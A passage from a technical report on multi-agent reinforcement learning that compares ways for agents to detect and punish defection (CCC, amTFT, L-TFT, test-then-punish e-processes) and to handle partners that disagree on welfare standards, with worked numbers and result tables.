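3. It takes a low percentile q of the totals from the cooperative games and the mean of the totals from the exploited games.
4. It combines them as (1 − λ) × the percentile + λ × the mean, and defects whenever its real total is below the result.

The simulations do not depend on what the real partner does, so the designer can run them once and store the reference levels. For a game of 1,000 turns this takes 64,000 simulated turns, far fewer than amTFT needs if it has to run rollouts after every deviation.

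Lowering q or raising λ lowers the reference level, so there are fewer false punishments but more missed defections. Rubinstein (1979), in *An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses*, described the same trade-off for tax authorities, who cannot tell evasion from an honest oversight. If they are lenient towards accidents, they encourage people to offend on purpose.

The two settings act on different timescales, however. Take the earlier rates of 2 and 1, and suppose that luck leaves a tenth of cooperative games below 185 points after 100 turns:

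| Turn | Mean total, both cooperate | 10th percentile | Mean total when exploited | Reference level, λ = 0.05 | Reference level, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 185 | 100 | 181 | 168 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,953 | 1,000 | 1,905 | 1,762 |

With λ = 0.05, most of the slack after 100 turns comes from q. After 1,000 turns, slightly more than half comes from λ, because luck partly evens out while the allowance from λ grows in proportion to the length of the game. It makes sense to use q to allow for luck and λ to allow for lasting differences, such as a stranger who cooperates a little less skilfully than the agent's own copies.

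With a q of 10% and no leniency, about a tenth of cooperative games would be below the reference level on any given turn. More than a tenth would fall below it at some point, so the agent would falsely punish in more than 10% of games. These punishments tend to be short, since defecting on a cooperator usually raises the agent's own reward back above the reference level.

When its average reward is close to the threshold, the agent may switch back and forth too quickly for either policy to take effect. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest using two thresholds to prevent this. With leniencies of 0.3 and 0.1 in the same example, the agent would start to defect when its average fell below 1.7 and return to cooperation only when it rose above 1.9. This gap amounts to 20 points of total reward after 100 turns and 200 after 1,000, so the stretches between switches get longer as the game goes on. The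 agent also takes longer to reconcile. If it earns 2.5 per turn while punishing a partner that has gone back to cooperating, the punishment lasts about 34 turns when it starts at turn 100, and about 334 when it starts at turn 1,000.

### Results in Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer tested CCC in Fishery, the lake game mentioned earlier, in which young fish mature as they swim across to the other player. Each player moves on its own 5×5 side and cannot see the other side. A young fish is worth 1 to the player that catches it and a mature fish is worth 3, so a player that catches a young fish deprives its partner of a possible 3.

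An amTFT agent could not compute a debit here because it would not see its partner catch the fish. But a defecting partner sends fewer mature fish across, which lowers the agent's catch. In simulated games with q at 10% and λ at 0.05, the agent's total stayed mostly above the reference level with a cooperator, and soon fell below it in most games with a defector.

The researchers drew policies at random from 50 trained pairs and matched them with opponents they had not trained against, in games of 1,000 steps. On the three measures used for amTFT, the scores were:

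| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cooperation | 141 | −36 | −31 |
| Pure defection | 64 | 0 | −34 |
| CCC | 125 | −3 | 64 |

A defector earned 172 points against a pure cooperator. Against CCC it earned at most about 77, assuming a cooperator did no better with CCC than with another cooperator. The CCC agent earned only 3 points less than if it had defected from the start. The main loss came when two CCC agents played each other. They kept 79% of the gain from mutual cooperation, probably because one or both sometimes mistook a poor run of fish for defection.

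### CCC and amTFT in Pong

CCC also works when the agent can see everything, so Peysakhovich and Lerer compared it with amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma, using the same trained policies for both. They then ran the risky version described earlier, in which a conceded point costs 20 with probability 0.1 instead of always 2:

| Game | Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
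| Ordinary Pong | CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Ordinary Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | Pure cooperation | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky Pong | Pure defection | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, CCC did at least as well as amTFT on every measure and needed much less computation. The researchers report a similar result for Coins on an 8×8 board.

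In risky Pong, a CCC agent lost about half as much to a defector as a pure cooperator did, and its partner earned 5.7 more by defecting than by cooperating. The losses came too rarely for the agent to notice them in time. In the ordinary game, a defector scores about 12 points against a cooperator. If each point has a 10% chance of causing a loss, the cooperator gets through all 12 without one in 28% of games. In the other games, the first loss comes at about the fifth point on average, so the defector has usually scored several times before the agent has any sign of it. An amTFT agent doesn't have to wait for a loss, because it estimates the expected gain from a stroke when the partner makes it.

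AmTFT did not clearly succeed in the risky game either. Two amTFT agents kept only 43% of the gain from cooperation, down from 73% in ordinary Pong, while two CCC agents kept all of it. Noisier rollouts could explain the drop by causing more false punishments, though rare losses of 20 also make the measured averages less reliable.

### Choosing between expected gains and results

The choice between amTFT and CCC depends first on what the agent can observe. amTFT requires the agent to see its partner's actions and know its partner's rewards, while CCC requires only the agent's own rewards and a simulator that matches the real environment. If fish are scarcer than in the simulator, for example, the agent will punish a cooperative partner for the shortage. When an unknown factor scales both players' rewards equally, Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest monitoring the difference or ratio between those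 rewards instead, which requires knowing what the partner earns.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) studies agents that can see their partners' behaviour but not their rewards. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and applies it to what happens to the others to estimate their rewards. These agents learned to cooperate in three sequential social dilemmas, and in two of them they matched agents that saw the true rewards. An amTFT agent might estimate debits the same way, but nobody appears to have tried this, and the estimates would be wrong if the partner's reward function differed from its own.

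When the agent has enough information for either scheme, the choice depends on how quickly defection shows up in its rewards. The designer can use the games already simulated for CCC to find the turn by which, say, 90% of the exploited totals have fallen below the reference level. If that turn comes early, CCC is the better choice because it takes less computation. If it comes near the end of the game or not at all, the agent should judge expected gains instead. In risky Pong, a cooperator has to concede 22 points, nearly twice as many as a defector scores in a game, before it has a 90% chance of suffering even one loss.

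People respond to both a partner's intentions and the outcomes. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), one player split $10 by choosing among three dice, each weighted towards a selfish, fair or generous split. The other player could then add to or subtract from the first player's payoff. A selfish result lowered this adjustment by $4.29 compared with a fair one, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by only $1.47. In repeated games where players could see each other's intentions, however, Rand and Fudenberg found that most people responded to intentions alone, and that cooperation was higher than when intentions were hidden.

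Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that agents will need to combine the two signals. A simple way to do this would be to run amTFT and also check the agent's total reward against CCC's reference level. The debit would catch a defector before its damage reduces the agent's rewards, and the check on total reward would catch a partner that harms the agent without gaining anything, which a debit cannot detect.

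## Inferring defection from noisy behaviour

amTFT prices each of the partner's actions, and CCC adds up the agent's own rewards. Neither estimates which policy the partner is following. An agent can treat that question as one of statistical inference. A single move seldom settles it, because a cooperative partner may choose between moves at random, explore while it learns, or make mistakes. A longer run of moves gives better evidence, but a defector can keep exploiting the agent while the evidence builds up.

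### Grading the partner's cooperation

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, gave their agent a continuous range of policies instead of two. The designer trains π^C and π^D as before, and the agent blends them during play:

π_c(a | s) = c × π^C(a | s) + (1 − c) × π^D(a | s)

The weight c, between 0 and 1, is the policy's degree of cooperation. Suppose a coin belonging to the other player lies one step to the right, and π^C steps right with probability 0.05 and π^D with probability 0.95. The blend with c = 0.6 steps right with probability 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.41. Blending takes almost no computation, whereas training a separate policy for each degree would take a full training run per policy. The degrees only rank policies, so a policy with c = 0.6 is more cooperative than one with c = 0.3 but not twice as cooperative.

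Blending move by move may not produce intermediate behaviour in every game. In the earlier example of a room where players cooperate on the left and defect on the right, a player with c = 0.5 would wander in the middle. Wang and colleagues therefore matched eleven degrees of cooperation against one another in two games. In Apple-Pear, one player gets 1 for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, the other has the opposite preference, and each step reduces a player's reward by 0.01. A cooperator collects only the fruit it prefers, while a defector takes both. In Fruit Gathering, which Leibo and colleagues called Gathering, defectors fire a beam to remove their rival. In both games, when one player lowered its degree of cooperation, it earned more and the other earned less, and the total reward was highest when both cooperated.

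The two games differ in how much cooperation raises the total reward. The workshop version, *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, reports total rewards of 1.49 to 1.74 in Apple-Pear, depending on the policies. In Fruit Gathering, one player's reward ranges from about 36 to 118, but the total ranges only from 151 to 157. Firing the beam mostly moves apples from one player to the other, and mutual cooperation yields a total at most 4% higher than mutual defection.

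The agent estimates its partner's degree of cooperation with a recurrent neural network, which processes recent screen images in order and keeps a memory of the earlier ones. The network was trained on games in which the observed player followed either π^C, labelled 1, or π^D, labelled 0. It outputs the probability that the label is 1, which the agent treats as the degree of cooperation. The training sequences were 3 to 8 images long in Apple-Pear and 40 to 70 in Fruit Gathering. In tests on blends of the two policies, the output rose almost linearly with the true degree of cooperation. The researchers fitted a separate line for each policy the agent itself might be using, and the agent uses these lines to correct the output.

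A designer cannot count on such a straight line, because the probability that a partner is fully cooperative differs from its degree of cooperation. Suppose π^C takes a harmful action on 10% of turns and π^D on 90%. A partner with c = 0.6 takes it on 42% of turns, or 21 out of 50. Given those 50 turns, an ideal classifier built to distinguish only the two pure policies would give odds of 43 million to one that the partner was following π^C. The designer therefore has to check the network on blends of the two policies, and check it again after lengthening the sequences.

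Wang and colleagues also argue that the network can grade policies that are not blends of π^C and π^D, because it recognises patterns such as how often a player fires, but they tested only blends. A network that relies on firing would probably misjudge a partner that crowds the agent away from the apples without firing.

### Replying slightly more cooperatively

One reading from the network may be wrong, so the agent keeps a running average:

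new estimate = (1 − η) × old estimate + η × latest reading

Wang and colleagues write η as α, but this report uses α for the punishment factor. They set η to 1 in Apple-Pear, which means no smoothing, and to 0.02 in Fruit Gathering.

The agent then plays the blend whose degree of cooperation is the estimate plus a small extra amount called the reciprocation level. Without this addition, two copies that began by defecting could keep matching each other's defection. With an extra 0.05, one copy moves to 0.05, the other replies with 0.10, and they climb step by step to full cooperation. Against a constant defector, the agent stays at 0.05 and loses little.

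An implementation must add this extra amount after the averaging. The paper uses one symbol for both the estimate and the agent's own degree, which leaves the order unclear. If the agent added 0.05 to the running average itself on every turn, with η = 0.02, it would drift up to full cooperation even with a partner that always defects.

In self-play, the agents reached full cooperation from all four combinations of cooperative and defecting starts. This took only a few episodes in Apple-Pear but longer in Fruit Gathering, where one player's firing makes the other more likely to fire.

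The researchers also matched the agent with a partner that alternated between π^C and π^D on a fixed schedule, switching every 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and every 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. The agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator would have, and the pair earned more than if the agent had always defected. But the estimates became less accurate when the partner switched frequently, because the partner could switch again just as the agent had adjusted.

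Smoothing explains much of this lag in Fruit Gathering. With η = 0.02, the estimate takes 34 steps to move halfway to a new value. If a partner switches every 100 steps, the agent's degree of cooperation averages 0.38 while the partner defects and 0.62 while it cooperates, even with perfect readings. If the partner switches every 500 steps, the averages are 0.10 and 0.90. The readings add further delay because each uses the last 50 images. A larger η would shorten the lag but make the estimate more sensitive to the network's errors.

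These comparisons are easy to pass. The partner kept to its schedule whatever the agent did, so any defection raised the agent's reward. An agent that played the blend with c = 0.5 throughout would have passed both comparisons without observing its partner. The results therefore don't show whether a selfish partner would earn more by cooperating, which IncentC measures for amTFT.

### Testing a partner that is still learning

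A partner that learns during the game is harder to judge. At first it tries actions at random, so a learner that will end up cooperating can look like a defector. Clifton and Riché (2020), in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, designed learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) for this case. An L-TFT agent is itself still learning. It learns a cooperative policy from the players' total reward and a punishing policy that minimises the partner's reward. It then tests two hypotheses:

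- H₀: the partner is following an algorithm that learns the cooperative policy;
- H₁: the partner is not following such an algorithm.

The agent needs to know how a cooperative learner would behave at each stage. It assumes such a learner chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is an action's estimated value to the pair and τ is a temperature that falls on a set schedule. Suppose defecting is worth 2 less than cooperating. The learner then defects 27% of the time at τ = 2, but only 2% of the time at τ = 0.5. Ten defections in 40 rounds would therefore be normal early in the game, but later would be strong evidence that the partner is not a cooperative learner. The agent doesn't know the partner's initial temperature, so it tries several values and keeps the one that best explains the partner's actions.

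The agent compares this cooperative model with a flexible one, a network that learns to predict the partner's actions without assuming anything about its aims. If the cooperative model predicts the actions about as well as the flexible one, the agent has no reason to reject H₀. Statisticians call this a goodness-of-fit test. At the end of each 20-turn episode, the agent uses a bootstrap to allow for chance:

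1. For each model, it takes the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the partner's recent actions.
2. It draws a random sample from each list, with replacement, and subtracts the flexible model's average from the cooperative model's.
3. It repeats this many times, which gives a range of plausible differences.
4. It finds the q-th quantile of these differences, averages it with the results from recent episodes, and punishes if the average is below 0.

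The cutoff q, which is unrelated to the percentile in CCC, sets how strong the evidence of defection must be before the agent punishes. Suppose the cooperative model does worse by 0.05 on average, and the resampled differences have a standard deviation of 0.04. The q-quantile of these differences is −0.045 for q = 0.55, −0.023 for q = 0.75 and +0.016 for q = 0.95. The agent would punish at the two lower cutoffs but not at the highest.

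Inference can also go wrong when two equally short routes lead to the same coin. The routes should have equal Q values, but a network's estimates may differ by 0.1. At a temperature of 0.05, the cooperative model would then favour one route by more than seven to one, and a partner that took the other would look like a defector. Clifton and Riché avoid this by treating Q values within 0.25 of each other as equal.

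An L-TFT agent punishes for one episode and announces the punishment. Another L-TFT agent does not retaliate against an announced punishment, which prevents the cycles of punishment that can trap two amTFT agents. But a defector could make the same announcement to excuse its behaviour, and the experiments included no such partner.

The experiments included an exploiter that knew how the test worked and what cutoff it used. It ran the test on its own behaviour, acted selfishly when it expected to pass, and cooperated otherwise. With q = 0.95, L-TFT agents reached mutual cooperation with one another and with this exploiter in both the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. They also punished a simple selfish learner, though doing so greatly reduced their own payoffs.

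### Choosing how sensitive the test should be

Clifton and Riché then treated the choice of q as a game between two designers. The first chooses q for an L-TFT agent. The second enters either an L-TFT agent or an exploiter, and chooses the cutoff that it uses or expects. Each pair of agents played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 4,000 turns, with −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and −3 and 0 when only one defects. The table gives some of the average rewards per turn, with the first designer's agent listed first:

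| First agent's cutoff | Partner: L-TFT, q = 0.55 | Partner: L-TFT, q = 0.95 | Partner: exploiter, q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| 0.75 | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.21, −1.35 |
| 0.95 | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

An exploiter that expects a cutoff of 0.95 gets −0.98 if it is right, about the same as if both agents always cooperated. If the agent uses 0.55 instead, the exploiter gets −1.81. A designer can therefore deter exploiters by making the cutoff hard to predict.

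In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both designers randomise. The first chooses a cutoff of 0.95 with probability 0.88 and a cutoff of 0.55 otherwise. With probability 0.88, the second enters an L-TFT agent with a cutoff of 0.55, and otherwise enters the exploiter built for a cutoff of 0.95. The first designer's expected reward is −1.23, which keeps 77% of the gain from mutual cooperation, and the second's is −1.08, which keeps 92%.

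The exact probabilities deserve little weight because the average rewards have standard errors of up to 0.1, while the second designer's six options differ by only about 0.07 against the first designer's equilibrium mixture. The exploiter's loss from misjudging the cutoff is much larger than these errors.

Most of the losses came early in the game. By the last ten episodes, every pairing, including those with exploiters, was within 0.03 of the reward for mutual cooperation. The falling temperature probably explains this, because a defection is easier to detect once a cooperative learner would hardly ever defect. The exploiter also considers only whether it will pass the next test. One that planned further ahead might do better by concentrating its defections in the early episodes.

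L-TFT shares amTFT's need to know the partner's rewards. Clifton and Riché call this perhaps their most restrictive assumption.

### Limiting the chance of ever punishing a cooperator

An L-TFT agent tests its partner 200 times in 4,000 turns. If each test had an independent 5% chance of mistaking a cooperative partner for a defector, the agent would make about ten such mistakes per game. Averaging the results over several episodes may reduce this number but doesn't guarantee any particular upper limit.

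*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that stay valid however often the agent checks them. Players agree to randomise in a repeated matrix game, for example by cooperating with probability 0.9 in every round. They see each other's moves but not the probabilities behind them, so one defection doesn't prove that a player has broken the agreement. The paper compares this to anti-doping control, where officials look for a series of measurements that would be very unlikely in a clean athlete.

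The test works like a series of bets. The agent starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and bets all of it on each of the partner's moves, at odds that are fair if the partner keeps to the agreement. Suppose the agent suspects that the partner cooperates with probability 0.7 instead of the agreed 0.9. When the partner cooperates, the agent's money is multiplied by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. When the partner defects, it is multiplied by 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the partner keeps to the agreement, the average multiplier is 0.9 × (0.7/0.9) + 0.1 × (0.3/0.1) = 1, so the agent cannot expect to make money.

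Statisticians call this amount an e-process. It is never negative, and if the partner is honest, its expected value is at most 1, whatever rule the agent uses to decide when to stop. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of it ever reaching 1/γ is at most γ. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the simple example that in a series of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most a half. With γ = 5%, the agent punishes once it has 20 units, and its chance of ever punishing an honest partner is at most 5%, even in an endless game.

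If the partner really does cooperate with probability 0.7, it will typically cooperate 14 times and defect 6 times in 20 rounds. The agent then has 0.78¹⁴ × 3⁶ units, or about 22, which is just enough to punish. An honest partner would typically defect twice in that time, leaving the agent with about 0.1. In general, detection takes roughly ln(1/γ) divided by the average growth in the logarithm of the agent's money. Here this growth is

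0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154 per round

Since ln 20 is 3.0, detection takes about 20 rounds. The same calculation gives approximate times for other cases:

| Partner's actual probability of cooperating | Rounds to detect it, γ = 5% | Rounds to detect it, γ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67 | 104 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |

Halving the deviation from 0.2 to 0.1 more than triples the detection time, while reducing the risk of false punishment from 5% to 1% lengthens it by only about half.

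In a game of known length, the agent can use a lower threshold without raising its risk above γ. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to calculate one. The agent can still stop testing early, but the guarantee no longer holds if it continues past the length it fixed in advance.

### When the agent does not know how the partner would deviate

The agent usually can't know that a dishonest partner would cooperate with probability 0.7. Capitaine and colleagues replace this number with how often the partner has made each move, after adding one imaginary observation of each so that no estimate is zero. This makes detection slower. After 20 typical rounds the agent has only about 5 units, and it needs about 30 rounds to reach 20 units.

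The researchers prove that the expected detection time is at most 10 × ln(1/γ)/ε², plus a term proportional to 1/ε⁵, where ε is the smallest deviation the test must catch. With ε = 0.2 and γ = 5%, the first term alone is about 750 rounds. The proof guarantees that detection takes a finite time, but simulation gives a far better estimate of that time.

Once a player fails the test, everyone defects forever. For this threat to work, the players must care about rewards beyond the detection time d. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the condition is

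δ^d ≥ (highest payoff − (1 − γ) × agreed payoff) / (highest payoff − punishment payoff)

With the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and both players cooperating with probability 0.9, the three payoffs are 1, 0.578 and 0.2. If detection takes 30 rounds, δ must be at least 0.98, compared with 0.53 if the players could see each other's probabilities. Even with a large enough δ, the theorem only limits the gain from deviating to ε + γ per round. In this example that is 0.25, or 1.25 points in the original payoffs, so the guarantee is weak unless both ε and γ are small.

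The theorem also covers only stationary deviations, in which the partner uses the same probabilities from the first round onwards. Suppose the partner instead keeps to the agreement for 1,000 rounds and then starts cooperating with probability 0.7. Those 1,000 rounds keep the estimated frequencies close to the agreed ones, and the agent's losing bets have left it with only about 0.02 units. The agent therefore takes about 200 rounds to detect the change, instead of 30. A CCC agent has the same problem with a partner that starts defecting after a long period of cooperation.

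### Testing in batches

Capitaine and colleagues solve this problem with a second test that uses only recent rounds. The players divide the game into batches of equal length, compare the frequencies in each batch with the agreement, and punish forever if the difference is too large. Suppose a batch lasts 100 rounds and the players punish anyone who defects 20 times or more. An honest partner defects 10 times on average and reaches 20 in about 0.2% of batches. A partner that cooperates with probability 0.7 reaches 20 in 99% of them, however well it behaved before.

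This rule limits every kind of deviation, because a partner that defects more than 19 times in a batch is always punished. A partner that keeps count can still defect 19 times in every batch without punishment, and can do so early in the batch, when rewards are discounted less.

The drawback is that the risk of false punishment keeps growing, in this example from about 1% after 500 rounds to 50% after 35,000. The researchers prove that when the agreement involves randomising, a batch test with a reasonable tolerance will eventually punish an honest player with probability 1. The players can still do well on average if the punishment comes so late that they hardly care about the remaining rewards.

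The batch strategy is close to an equilibrium from almost any point in the game, while the result for the continuous test applies only from the start. But the proof requires very long batches. For two players with two actions each, a tolerance of 0.1 on the payoff scale requires batches of about 1.1 million rounds, and the players must be patient enough to care about rewards that far ahead.

The continuous test suits a designer who is mainly worried about false punishment, while the batch test suits one who is mainly worried about a partner that adapts its behaviour to the test.

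### Carrying the test over to amTFT

Every round of a repeated matrix game offers the same choice, so how often a player takes each action summarises its behaviour well. In Coins, however, a partner could save its permitted deviations for the turns when it stands next to the agent's coin, so an amTFT agent would need fair odds for each state. It could use π^C(a | s) as the agreed probability and an equal mixture of π^C and π^D as the suspected one. If the partner follows π^C, the average multiplier is then 1 in every state, so Ville's inequality still holds.

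However, this version would punish cooperative strangers. Suppose π^C takes one of two equally short routes 99% of the time, while π^D takes each route half the time. If a partner takes the less common route once, the agent multiplies its money by 25.5 and immediately passes the threshold of 20. Grim Trigger failed in the Coins tournament for much the same reason.

Testing debits instead of actions would avoid this problem. The appendix to *Test-then-Punish* describes an e-process for noisy numbers, which can be adapted to the balance W. If each debit has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, the amount after n turns is exp(κW − κ²σ²n/2), where κ sets the size of the bets. Instead of using amTFT's fixed threshold, the agent would punish when W reaches

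ln(1/γ)/κ + κσ²n/2

With γ = 5%, σ = 0.2 and κ = 0.55, this threshold starts at about 5.4 and rises to 10.9 by turn 500. A cooperative partner whose true debits are all 0 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching it. With a fixed threshold of 6, the risk was 18% over 500 turns and would approach 100% in an endless game. However, a thief could take nine coins without punishment by turn 500 under the rising threshold, compared with five under the fixed one.

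The guarantee also requires the debits to be unbiased. With the bias of 0.02 points per turn from the earlier example, the balance would rise faster than the threshold and pass it after about 600 turns. The guarantee would also fail if the balance could not fall below zero.

Unlike amTFT, test-then-punish never forgives. If the agent started a new test after each punishment, every test would add another 5% risk of a false alarm. It could instead allow a 2.5% risk for the first test and halve it for each later test, which would keep the total within 5%. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, each halving adds only about 4.5 rounds to the detection time.

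A temporary punishment must also cancel everything the partner gained before the agent detected the defection. In the same example, the partner gains about 0.38 points per round by deviating, or 11.4 over 30 rounds. Mutual defection reduces the partner's payoff by 1.89 points per round, so the punishment would have to last at least seven rounds, and longer if the partner discounts future rewards.

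## When partners disagree about what cooperation is

All the methods so far are meant to detect a partner that doesn't cooperate, and they assume that both designers mean the same thing by cooperation. In amTFT, π^C maximises the sum of the players' rewards. This choice hardly matters in Coins, where the players are in identical positions and would leave each other's coins alone under any even-handed standard. When their positions differ, reasonable designers can choose different standards, and two agents built to cooperate may fail to cooperate with each other.

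### One game, three reasonable answers

In the repeated game from Stastny and colleagues mentioned earlier, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players want to go to the same concert, but player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky. They could also toss a coin that both can see, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. A welfare function scores these outcomes by combining the two payoffs, and three common ones disagree:

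| Outcome | Payoffs | Sum | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Bach | 4, 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Always Stravinsky | 2, 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Fair coin toss | 3, 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

If the players choose Bach with probability p, their expected payoffs are 2 + 2p and 2 − p. The product of these is highest at p = 1/2, which is a fair coin.

The sum counts every point equally, and maximising the smaller payoff protects whoever is worse off. The product gives the same answer whatever units the payoffs are in. If player 2's payoffs were three times as large, the sum would be higher for Stravinsky, by 8 to 7, but the product would still be highest for the fair coin. A fourth rule, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each player the same fraction of its best possible payoff. Here it also selects the coin toss, which gives both players three quarters of their best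 payoff.

No welfare function has every attractive property, so a better learning algorithm cannot settle which one to use. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls this a choice of axiom rather than optimiser. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) plans joint routes for two selfish agents, compares all four rules, and notes that the chosen plan may depend on the rule.

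Some demands are still unreasonable. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), player 2 would prefer the second, but all three functions in the table rank the first higher. Symmetric games cause no disagreement if the players can toss a shared coin. With payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), the coin gives each player 2.5 on average, which is acceptable under every welfare function that treats the players alike. Disagreement arises in what Stastny and colleagues call asymmetric bargaining problems, where the players prefer different efficient outcomes and their positions are not interchangeable.

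The possible standards also form a continuum. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, reward agents with

u = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where a is the weight on the agent's own reward and ρ controls the concern for equality. With a = 1/2, this ranks outcomes by their sum at ρ = 1, by their product as ρ approaches 0, and by the smaller payoff as ρ approaches minus infinity. In the concert game, a designer who sets ρ to 0 wants Bach half the time, while one who sets it to −1 wants Bach 24% of the time.

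*Normative conflict and history dependence* (2018) reports an experiment with repeated coordination games in which people also found it hard to coordinate when equality conflicted with efficiency. Humans and AI agents can also follow different norms when they bargain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), humans offered one chip for each chip they requested, while agents built on the language model GPT-4o generally offered more than they requested. Bayesian agents had many of their offers rejected but captured the largest surplus.

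### Training for a chosen standard

Stastny and colleagues generalise amTFT to amTFT(w), which trains π^C to maximise any welfare function w. The rest of the algorithm stays the same, so the agent now measures the partner's gains relative to the new π^C. In the original amTFT, π^C maximises the sum of both players' rewards, so the agent loses at least as much from a partner's deviation as the partner gains. Under another welfare function, the agent may lose less.

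The experiments compared the sum with an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the difference between the players' recent rewards:

w = V₁ + V₂ − β × (average difference in recent rewards)

The researchers chose these two mainly for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise both turn by turn. In the concert game, if the penalty is β times each turn's difference, Bach scores 5 − 3β and Stravinsky scores 4, so Stravinsky scores higher whenever β is above 1/3.

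They tested agents in four environments:

| Environment | Can a player gain by defecting? | Do reasonable standards conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No |
| Coins | Yes | No |
| Repeated concert game | No | Yes |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes |

In the asymmetric Coin Game, two coins appear at once. The players can collect the Cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, while only the player of the matching colour can collect the Disagreement coin. Always sharing the Cooperation coin maximises the players' total reward but benefits one player more. A designer who cares about equality would let the other player occasionally take a Disagreement coin without punishment.

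The researchers used the score described earlier, which is 1 when the players do as well as possible by at least one of the welfare functions. In the concert game, always meeting at Bach and always meeting at Stravinsky both score 1, so the score shows whether the players cooperated but not which of them the outcome favored.

### Agents that cooperate only with their own kind

The concert game gave very different results from the Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins, where separately trained agents generally cooperated. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft from March 2021, report these average payoffs from 40 training runs:

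| Standards the agents followed | Trained together | Trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Both the sum | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 |
| Both inequity-averse | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.00, 2.00 |
| One of each | Not applicable | 0.00, 0.00 |

Agents with the same standard lost almost nothing by training separately. Agents with different standards lost everything, whichever player followed which.

The problem can arise even if the designer never chooses a welfare function. The draft also reports tests of LOLA, a method in which each learner accounts for how its own updates will affect its partner's learning. Different LOLA runs settled near payoffs of (4, 1), (3, 1.5) or (2, 2), which respectively maximise the sum, the product and the smaller of the two payoffs. Policies that trained together earned average payoffs of 2.69 and 1.34, but policies from different runs earned only 1.30 and 0.70 when paired.

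In the asymmetric Coin Game, amTFT agents trained separately had these scores. The last row and column are for agents that accept either standard:

| First player's standard | Partner: sum | Partner: inequity-averse | Partner: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The effect of disagreement depended on which player used which standard. Cooperation fell to 0.12 when the first player used the sum and the second used inequity aversion, but it was 0.92 when the standards were swapped. A plausible explanation is that the first player benefits more from the Cooperation coins. If so, each agent in the low-scoring pairing follows the standard that favours it, and the second player takes coins that the first player's standard does not allow. In the swapped pairing, each agent would take less than its partner's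 standard allows, so neither would have a reason to punish the other.

### Missed disagreement and mistaken punishment

In the concert game, amTFT fails because it doesn't detect the disagreement. Suppose player 1 aims to maximize the sum of payoffs and always chooses Bach, while player 2 is inequity-averse and always chooses Stravinsky. Player 1 expects player 2 to choose Bach and earn 1, but player 2 earns 0, so player 1 records a debit of −1. By the same reasoning, player 2 records a debit of −2. Neither balance rises, so neither player punishes the other, and both keep earning 0. Player 1 would earn 2 by switching to Stravinsky, and player 2 would earn 1 by switching to Bach, but neither has a policy for giving in.

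In the asymmetric Coin Game, an agent that cooperates by maximizing the sum of the players' rewards detects that an inequity-averse partner behaves differently, but mistakes the difference for defection. When the partner takes a Disagreement coin, it gains more than it would under the sum-maximizing policy, so the agent's balance grows until the agent punishes. Punishment cannot correct the partner's behaviour, because the partner has only one cooperative policy. When the agent returns to cooperation, the partner takes Disagreement coins again and the agent punishes again.

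Raising the threshold would only delay the mistaken punishment in the Coin Game and would make no difference in the concert game.

### Checking for disagreement before punishing

Stastny and colleagues' solution, amTFT(W), gives the agent a set W of acceptable welfare functions. The agent starts with one of them, chosen at random or by preference, and then applies two checks in order:

1. If the partner appears to be following a different welfare function, the agent draws a new one from W and plays the cooperative policy for it.
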